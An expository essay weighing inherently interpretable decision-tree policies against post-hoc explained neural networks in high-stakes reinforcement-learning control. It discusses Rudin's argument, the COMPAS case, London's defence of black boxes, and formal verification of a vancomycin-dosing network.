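# Inherently interpretable policies versus explained neural networks in high-stakes control

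## Policies, decision trees and explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and faces a new state. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The strongest learned policies are usually neural networks, which compute each action using thousands to millions of parameters. No one can tell from those parameters why a network driving a car, for example, brakes at one moment and not at the next.

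A neural network policy that people cannot read is tolerable in a video game, but less so when it steers a vehicle or sets a drug dose. An engineer can instead use a readable policy, such as a small decision tree, or keep the network and add an explanation afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models where predictions carry high stakes. Control differs from prediction in several ways, and how far her argument applies to control depends on what counts as a tree, an explanation and a loss of performance.

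### States, actions and return

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R that gives a number for each pair of state and action, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution T₀ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is then a function from states to actions. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the aim of training is to make the expected return as high as possible:

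J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ],  t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, E is the average over random starts and transitions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a two-by-two grid of cells, each one unit wide. The state is the centre of the agent's cell, which is x = 0.5, y = 1.5 for the top-left cell and x = 1.5, y = 0.5 for the bottom-right cell. The bottom-right cell is the goal. Every action taken there gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in place, while all other actions give 0. Each episode starts in one of the four cells with equal probability.

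A decision tree with one test is optimal here. The agent goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. From the top-left cell, where x is 0.5, it moves right for a reward of 0. Now x is 1.5, so it moves down, again for 0, and reaches the goal. There it keeps choosing "down" and earns 1 at every step. The return from this start is γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + …, which is γ²/(1 − γ), or 98.01 when γ = 0.99. Starting from either cell next to the goal gives 99, and starting at the goal gives 100, so the expected return is about 99.0. No policy can do better, because the tree takes a shortest route from every cell, even though it doesn't use y.

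Without the test, the tree must repeat a single action. "Always right" works from the bottom row, but from the top row the agent ends up against the right-hand wall and receives no reward, so the expected return falls to (1 + γ)/(4(1 − γ)), or 49.75. "Always down" gives the same expected return, and the other two actions do worse.

### What makes a tree readable

In a decision-tree policy, each internal node holds a yes/no test on the state and each leaf holds an action. A state follows one path from the root to a leaf. Most such trees use axis-aligned tests, such as x ≤ 1, which compare a single feature with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, so a smaller tree can express more, but each test is harder to understand.

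The usual terms for readability come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, such as a tree node that selects patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Decomposability depends on the inputs as much as on the tree, since a reader learns very little from a test on an anonymous or heavily engineered feature. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) credit trees with both properties only if the tree is small enough and its inputs are meaningful.

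Decision trees can also be formally checked. The tests along each path to a leaf define a region of the state space with straight boundaries, and the action is the same everywhere in that region. A program can therefore go through the leaves and calculate exactly how far a given state would have to shift before the action changed. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for a 769-node tree that plays the video game Pong, and needed under three seconds per state. On a neural network for the same game, a specialised verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and was still running after an hour on the fifth. The two checks used quite different software, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

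A person would struggle to follow those 769 nodes, however. As trees grow, reading them becomes impractical much sooner than checking them by machine. Published trees vary widely in size. Bastani and his co-authors balanced a pole on a cart with three nodes (one test and two leaves), but needed 9,757 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 50 nodes for its own method. Some trees are larger than they need to be. When Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), the cart-and-pole tree grew far larger than the task required, and they could cut it back to six leaves with no loss of performance.

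How hard a tree is to read also depends on whether the reader is following one decision or the whole policy. The tree's depth, the length of its longest path, limits the number of tests behind any one decision. The number of leaves equals the number of separate rules in the whole policy (*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, 2025). A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has a depth of ten. Someone investigating a single bad action can work through ten tests in a minute or two, while someone asked to approve the policy before it goes into service has 1,024 rules to read. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the two kinds of effort separately. They use the time a policy takes to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the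 size of the written-out policy as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Lipton had already pointed out that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 online participants to work out the yes/no outputs of small models by hand, and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. For decision trees, 717 participants (77%) got the right answer, against 556 (60%) for a neural network with only three hidden units. Guessing would give 50%. When asked what would happen if one input changed slightly, participants did as well as before on trees but no better than chance on the network. Accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations rose. The models were classifiers trained on artificial data, so the results concern following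 one decision rather than understanding a policy. In the experiments reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), more complicated rule sets mainly made readers slower and less satisfied, with much less effect on their accuracy. The delay may be acceptable to an auditor, but it is worse for an operator who has seconds to decide whether to intervene.

### Explanations produced afterwards

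A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, produced by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain: a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy.

- A saliency map highlights the parts of the input, often pixels, that most affected an action.
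- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in one decision.
- A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the state that would have led to a different action. *STACHE* (2025) pairs this with a measure of how stable the action is when the state varies.
- A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a tree, that someone trains to imitate the network and then reads for clues about it.
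- A policy summary presents selected episodes, critical states or a graph of typical situations, to give an overall picture of what the agent does.

Explanations of a neural network policy can be wrong. A saliency map may highlight an object that had little to do with the action, and a surrogate tree may choose "brake" where the network accelerates. The fidelity gap is the difference between an explanation and what the deployed policy computes. Its size is often unknown. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), summaries based on clustering typically come with no formal way to evaluate how closely they match the agent's real decision process or whether they hold in unfamiliar situations.

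### Three arrangements and the losses in each

A surrogate tree and a deployed tree can be the very same object. What matters is which model acts. In an explained network, the network acts and the explanation describes it. In the second arrangement, engineers train a network, train a tree to imitate it, and then put the tree in charge; this is a distilled tree. A directly trained tree has no network to imitate, because the training process optimises the return of the tree itself. (A network may still assist during training, for instance by estimating how good each state is.)

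| Arrangement | What acts | What people read | Losses that can arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained network | The network | A post-hoc explanation | Fidelity gap |
| Distilled tree | A tree that imitates the network | The same tree | Conversion loss; representation cost; training shortfall |
| Directly trained tree | A tree optimised for return | The same tree | Representation cost; training shortfall |

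The fidelity gap is a defect in the account people receive and takes nothing from the return. A network can perform superbly while its explanation misleads everyone. The other losses are all amounts of return. Representation cost is what remains out of reach because even the best tree of a given size falls short of the best policy of any form. Training shortfall is what goes missing because training did not find that best tree. Together they account for everything a deployed tree gives up:

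J(best policy) − J(deployed tree) = [J(best policy) − J(best tree)] + [J(best tree) − J(deployed tree)]

The first bracket is the representation cost and the second is the training shortfall. Neither can be negative.

Conversion loss is the return of the trained policy minus the return of the different policy deployed in its place. For a distilled tree, it is J(network) − J(deployed tree). Marton and colleagues call it information loss and point out that it also affects methods that train a "soft" tree, whose nodes blend several features, and then harden it into an ordinary one. A tree that stays in its final form throughout training has no conversion loss, though it may still perform badly.

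Papers tend to report conversion loss because it is easy to measure. It requires only running two policies and subtracting their scores, without knowing the best policy or the best tree. But the figure depends on how good the network was. On half-cheetah, Ringer and Tokic's network scored 8,898 and their tree 5,023, a conversion loss of 3,875. On the same kind of robot, Bastani and colleagues' network scored 4,189 and their tree 4,014, a loss of only 175. Ringer and Tokic's tree still had the higher score, though the two teams may not have used identical versions of the task. Conversion loss can also be negative. On one version of LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Ringer and Tokic measured 149 for the network and 233 for the tree.

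The grid world shows why it is useful to distinguish the losses. Kohler and colleagues note that an optimal expert can take any action in the goal cell, since every action there earns 1. Suppose the expert goes right from both left-hand cells, down from the top-right cell, and left in the goal. The expert then uses three different actions, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. An imitator might choose "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left". This tree matches the expert in three of the four cells, as many as the optimal tree does. But from the top-right cell it sends the agent left, then right again, and so on forever. Its expected return is 49.75, the same as that of the tree with no test.

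Both trees lose about 49.25, but for different reasons. For the tree with no test, the whole loss is representation cost, since no other tree of that size does better, and the remedy is to allow one more test. For the bad imitation, the representation cost is zero because a perfect tree of the same size exists. Its whole loss is training shortfall, which a larger tree would only hide. Since the expert was optimal, the conversion loss is also 49.25.

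### What is different about high-stakes control

High-stakes control here means any setting where a learned policy makes a series of decisions that can injure people or cause large losses. The standard examples are driving, air traffic control, industrial robots and medical treatment over time. It differs from one-off prediction, such as scoring a loan application.

*Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formulates ordinary classification as an MDP in which the state is a data point, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The next data point arrives at random regardless of the label, whereas in control the action helps determine what comes next. A prediction problem can become a control problem once people act on the predictions. Lipton recounts the case of a model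 that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a lower risk of death, which was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

A controller's actions affect later states, so its errors accumulate, and some lose far more reward than others. In a cart-pole task, for example, letting the pole fall loses all later reward. If a policy copies an expert with error rate ε over an episode of T steps, and one error can forfeit all later reward, the standard guarantee for imitation allows a loss that grows with εT². Bastani and colleagues show that the loss grows only in proportion to T if the copy is accurate in the critical states, where a wrong action loses the most reward. They also construct an MDP in which one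 policy disagrees with the optimal policy in a single state and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. The percentage of matching actions, a natural score for a classifier, can therefore rank two controllers in the wrong order.

Rewards are also delayed. In the grid world, the first move from the top-left cell earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, and its value becomes clear only when the agent reaches the goal. A training algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions contributed to the outcome, and an investigator has to do the same after an accident.

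This limits what a reader can learn from a policy alone. Anyone can read "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left" and quickly tell what the policy will do in each cell. But to see that it moves the agent back and forth along the top row forever, the reader must also know where each action leads and trace the policy's actions and their effects together. This back-and-forth movement is the policy's closed-loop behaviour, which is what happens over time as the policy and its environment affect each other. A person can trace it by hand when there are only four cells, but on a road or in a hospital, the reader seldom has a description of the environment as simple as the decision tree.

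## The case for policies that are interpretable by construction

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued against explained black boxes in the setting of single predictions, where nobody has to trace such a loop. The model takes in facts about a defendant, a patient or a borrower and returns a score, and someone acts on it. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model meant to reproduce most of what the black box does.

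### Rudin's argument

Her paper lists problems rather than deriving a result, but its core amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If one were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who cannot tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
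3. Explanations often leave out too much. A saliency map shows where a network is looking in an image, and not what it does with that part of the image.
4. An explained black box gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one.
5. It is a myth that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

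Conclusion: for high-stakes decisions, people should use inherently interpretable models instead of explained black boxes.

The first four premises describe the drawbacks of an explained black box. They would not settle the matter alone, since a hospital might accept a poor explanation in exchange for a much better diagnosis. Premise 5 removes that reason for accepting one. Rudin uses the same condition in proposing a regulation under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the task.

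Her example for premise 3 is a photograph of a Siberian husky. The saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute", because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. For premise 5 she cites her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team interpreted its results, found mistakes in the data and reprocessed it, so interpretability improved accuracy over successive rounds. More generally, she explains that finite data often leave a large "Rashomon set" of about equally accurate models, some of which are probably simple.

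Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. Finding the best sparse model is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what "interpretable" should mean there. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that in a high-stakes setting, the extra analyst and computer time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model.

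### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in decisions about bail, parole and sentencing. It scores how likely a person is to be arrested again, and its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS. The approximation depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too.

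Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found signs in data from Broward County, Florida, that the COMPAS score does not fall linearly with age. A linear model cannot fit a curve, and since age and race are correlated in the data, its race term can pick up some of the age effect that the model misses. ProPublica's model could therefore track COMPAS fairly closely while using a feature that COMPAS may not use. This kind of failure is worse than the 10% in premise 2, because the model misstates the reasons for COMPAS's scores even when it agrees with them. The finding does not show that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still call its dependence on race unclear.

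Against COMPAS, Rudin sets a model that fits in four lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this list. It searches for the rule list that minimises

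(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

and proves that it has found the minimum, which took under a minute on the Broward County data. The number λ is the price of a rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, sets it at 0.005, so an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error. Over ten splits of the data, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviations were nearly two points, so the two are effectively tied.

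Neither is very accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that 400 online participants, mostly without relevant expertise, were right 62% of the time when they predicted recidivism from short descriptions of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Premise 5 therefore holds here on a task where complicated methods have little room to improve accuracy, and it might not hold where they have more.

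Rudin says that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error (73% for 130 entries). The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the other questions concern a person's needs. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) counts up to 26 survey items behind the score for violent reoffending. The two counts may be compatible, since some of the inputs are subscales built from several answers. With 26 entries, the chance of at least one error drops to 23%, so Rudin's point about typing errors still holds but is weaker.

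Being readable does not make the short list fair. Both it and COMPAS wrongly predict arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Rudin, Wang and Coker say outright that they do not recommend using the list. They claim that anyone can see what it computes and so can criticise it.

COMPAS is also an awkward precedent for neural networks because its opacity comes from secrecy. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it, and the company has described it as a logistic regression on a few transformed variables. Engineers who train a neural controller have every parameter and can run the network on any state, but they still cannot follow how it works. The COMPAS case is convincing evidence that a surrogate can mislead careful people, but much weaker evidence that a readable model could replace a large network.

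### The premises restated for control

Premise 1 of Rudin's argument also applies to control. A surrogate tree that chose the network's action in every state would be the same policy and earn the same return, so engineers could deploy it instead of the network. But the premise covers only explanations that reproduce the whole policy. A narrower statement, such as "the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within five metres", can be exactly true of a network without replacing it. Proving such a statement about a network can be slow, as Bastani and colleagues' comparison on Pong suggests, but Rudin's argument does not rule it out.

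Premise 2 also holds in control, although 90% agreement means something different there. Suppose someone uses a surrogate tree to forecast what a vehicle will do over the next 50 steps. If the tree matches the network in 90% of states and the mismatches occur at random, it has a 0.5% chance of matching at all 50 steps. Even with 99% agreement, the chance is only 61%. After the first mismatch, the forecast may continue from a state that the vehicle never enters.

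Real mismatches are unlikely to occur at random, and a few in critical states can matter more than many elsewhere, as Bastani and colleagues showed for imitation learning. In control, premise 2 therefore needs a measure that weights each mismatch by the return at stake.

The complaint about saliency maps applies to single actions as well as single predictions. A map might highlight the same pedestrian whether the car is about to brake or accelerate. Control adds another problem, because the reason for an action is often its effect several steps later, and the map covers only one instant. A small tree doesn't show these later effects either, as the looping tree in the grid world demonstrated. Rudin and colleagues list as an open question whether interpretable models can have explanations that capture longer-term consequences.

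Under premise 4, there are more things to troubleshoot. After an accident, investigators of an explained network have to consider the network, the explanation and the simulator used for training. A tree policy needs no separate explanation, but it may still depend on a neural network. If the tree tests "distance to the nearest obstacle" and a neural vision system estimates that distance, the estimate is as opaque as before. Rudin and colleagues use a crash caused by a car's vision system to illustrate why reliability alone is not enough.

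Rudin also argues that people can more easily combine a model's output with outside information when the model is interpretable. COMPAS scores do not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this when they adjust them. If an insulin policy were a decision tree, a nurse who knows that a patient has skipped a meal could check whether the policy accounts for meals. This helps only if a person has time to step in, as a judge does but the supervisor of a fast-moving robot often does not.

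Premise 5 needs new evidence. Rudin makes the claim most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, but a controller may receive camera images. She extends the claim to images using neural networks with a built-in interpretable layer, not small trees, and these have been about as accurate as the original networks. Her comparisons also measure correct predictions rather than return. When training on a fixed dataset, an algorithm can compare thousands of trees on the same examples, but in control, changing one leaf of the tree changes which states the agent reaches, and therefore how much every other leaf matters.

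### Reinforcement learning as an open challenge

Rudin and colleagues made reinforcement learning the last of their ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. They wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, no general interpretable method performed well in deep reinforcement learning. They thought most of the progress had come from explaining networks after training. They counted Bastani and colleagues' method for extracting decision trees from networks as an example of this, although engineers can also deploy the extracted tree instead of the network.

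Rudin and colleagues also doubted whether a good readable policy always exists. They discuss PIRL, a system that represents policies as short programs in a readable language. Its programs did slightly worse than the neural networks they came from. Rudin and colleagues suggest this may be because the programs were approximations of a network and not interpretable models in their own right, which would be a problem with training. Alternatively, there may be no sparse rule-based policy that does well on those tasks, which would be a limit of the representation.

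For prediction, they have a rule of thumb for judging in advance whether a simple and accurate model exists. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, it probably does. They call for a similar test for policies but do not offer one. Without it, a team that spends months looking for a small tree and fails cannot tell whether to keep looking.

The survey makes a stronger claim in its opening principles. It argues that there is no reason to believe an interpretable robotic surgeon would be worse than a black-box one, given that interpretable networks match black boxes on the hardest computer vision benchmarks. But recognising what is in an image is only part of surgery, and those benchmarks do not test what happens after the robot moves. The survey's more cautious passage on reinforcement learning better reflects its evidence.

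The paper gives a small example of what reading a policy can offer. It plots a published tree for the cart-and-pole task against the pole's angle and velocity, which makes it easy to see that the policy treats left and right differently. Nothing in the task favours one side, but the paper notes that many reasonable policies for it are asymmetric, so someone still has to work out whether the asymmetry does any harm.

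Researchers who train tree policies have since adopted Rudin's argument as their motive. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, begin with high-stakes domains, describe post-hoc explanations of neural policies as possibly "incomplete or misleading", and call it more direct to learn an interpretable policy from the start. They cite Rudin for the distinction between the two approaches and for the difficulty of optimising sparse trees, but for the claim that explanations can mislead they cite a paper by Vos and Verwer on another way of training tree policies. They emphasise their results on return, running time and the size of problem their method can handle. Work of this kind, including direct training methods such as Marton and colleagues' SYMPOL, mostly bears on premise 5, and the researchers assume the case against explanations.

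### The dispute over what counts as interpretable

A common objection to Rudin's thesis is that "interpretable" has no settled meaning. Besides simulatability and decomposability, Lipton lists transparency of the training algorithm, and Billa and colleagues needed all three to classify the methods in their benchmark. Decision trees qualify as interpretable because they are simulatable, linear models because they are decomposable, and nearest-neighbour classifiers only because their algorithm is transparent. Someone can accept one of these grounds for calling a method interpretable without accepting the others. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) think a rigorous and widely accepted definition is unlikely ever to emerge.

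Rudin agrees that there cannot be an all-purpose definition of interpretability. She replies that performance has no such definition either, yet researchers choose accuracy, sensitivity or another measure to suit the problem, and nobody concludes that performance is meaningless. This is a fair answer for a team that chooses its measure before it starts. It works less well for her proposed regulation, under which a company and a regulator would have good reason to disagree about whether an interpretable alternative exists.

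A flexible definition of interpretability also makes premise 5 easier to defend than it should be. Rudin and colleagues concede that accuracy almost always suffers as models become sparser, particularly when they are extremely small. They deny only that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they count as interpretable a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images. But a tree that a person can work through by hand has to be sparse, so the loss of accuracy they concede applies to small decision-tree policies even if there is no general trade-off.

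Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, makes a similar distinction in medicine between two forms of interpretability by design. The strong form uses only simple models, which Grote thinks may not be feasible. The moderate form, which he finds much more promising, builds interpretable components into deep networks, such as a mammography network that compares cases somewhat as radiologists do. In control, his view would favour a partly interpretable network over a small decision tree for any task that depends on images.

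### Readable models that mislead

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that even a small decision tree can mislead a reader about why it made a prediction. In a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions, the path for one position tests five features, but two of them are enough to fix the prediction whatever the other three are. A reader who takes the whole path as the explanation will include three conditions that made no difference. They prove that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large, and they argue that people usually cannot remove it by inspection.

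Redundant tests on a decision tree's path could mislead an accident investigation. If a path tests speed, road surface and distance before it reaches "brake", an investigator may blame a faulty reading of the road surface when the car would have braked on any surface. Still, redundant tests are a milder defect than an explanation that misdescribes the model. The tree did run all those tests, whereas ProPublica's model relied on a feature that COMPAS may never have used. A program can also find the minimal reasons for a tree's decision efficiently, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count as a good reason to keep using trees. Their objection to reading explanations directly off the path shows that trees need computed explanations too, though these can come with a proof.

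Readers can also wrongly assume that the features in a tree cause the outcome. Small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree that is just as accurate, so a feature's presence in one tree does not show that it is a cause. Rudin regards this instability as an advantage because experts can choose the tree they find most sensible. She does not discuss the drawback for a controller, which is that each retraining may produce an unfamiliar policy that whoever approved the old one has to review from scratch.

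### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Some philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful but don't think this rules out using them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts often misreport how they reached a judgement, and people rely on their explanations anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they had saliency masks as well as the system's output. They also cite work which found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. They argue that doctors who can make such predictions have some causal understanding of the system, even if the explanation does not replicate its reasoning.

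This defence draws on the philosophy of science, where explanations are traditionally supposed to be true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, considers it misguided to make understanding machine learning models depend on true explanations. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and on this view a simplified account of a neural network could help people understand it in the same way.

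But a physicist who ignores friction knows roughly when it will matter, while the user of a surrogate tree usually doesn't know when the tree's simplifications will matter, which is the complaint in premise 2. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends a weak kind of understanding, in which a person grasps which features or counterfactuals a model uses and how they are connected. The paper requires the description to be faithful and the model to be reliable, and holds that even then the person does not gain the stronger understanding an explanation would provide.

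The defence is also strongest when the parties' interests align, as those of a radiologist and the maker of a diagnostic tool mostly do. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers situations where interests conflict, and cites repeated findings that people can manipulate explanation algorithms. After a crash, the manufacturer and the injured party have conflicting interests, so if the manufacturer chooses the explanation method, the injured party has little reason to accept its output. If the deployed policy is a decision tree, both sides can examine the rules that produced the action.

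A black box may still be better than any interpretable model. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five physiological variables and catches 75% of cases, while the other uses hundreds of variables in combinations nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. For every 1,000 patients who go on to have an arrest, the second model would catch 100 more. The paper first replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may often be true, but it is a prediction about further work and does not help a patient today. Under Rudin's proposed rule, the hospital could use the second model if the developer showed that no interpretable model matched it.

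## The case for keeping the neural network and explaining it

Defenders of explained networks start from cases like that hospital's, where nobody can read the best available model. They argue that the readable alternative also harms people, that an explanation can be useful without being complete, and that tests, proofs and safety devices can provide much of the assurance people want from a readable policy.

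### The cost of a weaker policy

In high-stakes control, the return lost by using a small tree instead of a neural network usually corresponds to real harm. If the return measures crashes or overdoses, a lower return means more of them. The patients harmed when a readable policy does slightly worse than a network are also harder to identify than a patient killed by a network's error, because nobody can tell which patients the network would have saved.

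The philosopher Alex London made the best-known version of this argument, for medicine, in 2019. People expect experts to explain their recommendations. Structural engineers can, because they know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood after half a century of using it. Their own judgement is often opaque too, since a doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient may be unable to explain why.

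London adds that relying too heavily on plausible explanations has sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent the cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to disprove it. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is poor, and that regulators should limit a system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit offsets the lost accuracy.

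London also defends the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, since the mistake would be in how doctors used it. A readable model may make this kind of mistake more likely, because people easily take its associations for causes.

The argument suits control better than prediction in one respect, because a clinical trial of a dosing policy also measures how each dose affects the patient's later states. But unlike aspirin, which is a single compound, a policy can prescribe something different in every state. A network may do well on average and still overdose patients in a rare combination of conditions that the trial never reached. Even a trial of 3,000 episodes without a disaster only rules out, with 95% confidence, a disaster rate above about one in 1,000.

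London's examples also involve a doctor who decides whether to give the patient the treatment. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Many controllers act autonomously, so the stronger objection applies to them.

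### Explanations that answer one question

For many purposes, an explanation doesn't have to match everything a network does, though Rudin objects that none can. A manufacturer may only want to know why its robot uses so much energy. An explanation that answers that question is enough, even if it is wrong about the robot's balance.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, set out to answer a question of this kind: which of an agent's habits drive the trade-off between two goals, such as speed and saving energy? They record 25 episodes of the agent at a given weighting of the two goals, cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 20 steps, and group similar stretches together. Then they train one policy on all the recordings and several more that each leave out one group. For each goal they calculate

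(return with all groups − return without this group) / return with all groups

If a policy trained without the robot's long leaps is slower but uses less energy, the leaps probably make the robot faster but use more energy. If removing a group of training data lowers the returns for both goals, the group may simply have contained good data. The method therefore gives the highest scores to groups whose removal helps one goal and hurts the other.

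However, the comparison includes only the newly trained policies, not the original network. The policy trained on all the recordings is a surrogate for that network, so there is still a fidelity gap. The gap matters less than it would for a complete account, because the surrogate only has to reproduce the trade-off. Rajapakse and his co-authors also print the network's returns next to the surrogate's, so readers can see part of the difference.

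### Testing and verification

Someone can also trust a network on grounds that have nothing to do with explanation. Testing is the simplest, but a test covers one input at a time. Formal verification covers every input in a region at once, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. For a network f, a region of inputs X and a required property ψ, the verifier tries to establish that

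ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

A verifier checks whether a property holds throughout a region of inputs by searching for a counterexample. If it finds one, engineers have a specific fault to fix, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

Most verifiers analyse the network in isolation, which is not enough for a controller because an action that looks safe can still lead to an unsafe state some steps later. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes why verifying the network together with its environment is harder, particularly when the environment is nonlinear. Tools that analyse the two together tend to handle large networks badly, while tools that treat them separately have to reconcile two different kinds of approximation. The approximation errors also build up from step to step, so it is difficult to prove anything about an unlimited period.

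Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, found a way around this for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network takes in the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. Let c be the concentration now, f(c) the dose the network chooses, and p the highest concentration that one unit of the drug can add, which depends on how fast the patient absorbs and clears it. The team needs the network to satisfy

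c + p × f(c) ≤ C_safe,  for every c from 0 to C_safe

where C_safe is the highest safe concentration. If the doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next, then whatever is already in the blood can only decline, and the new dose can add at most p × f(c). The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies again, and so on without end. An automated verifier checks the condition on the network, and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that the condition keeps the patient safe for ever.

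The result shows that a network can have a guarantee that holds for an unlimited time, even though nobody understands how the network picks a dose. But the guarantee applies to a simplified patient. The model treats the whole body as a single volume of fluid, the training data are synthetic, and the proof assumes that the patient's absorption and clearance rates are known. The guarantee also covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

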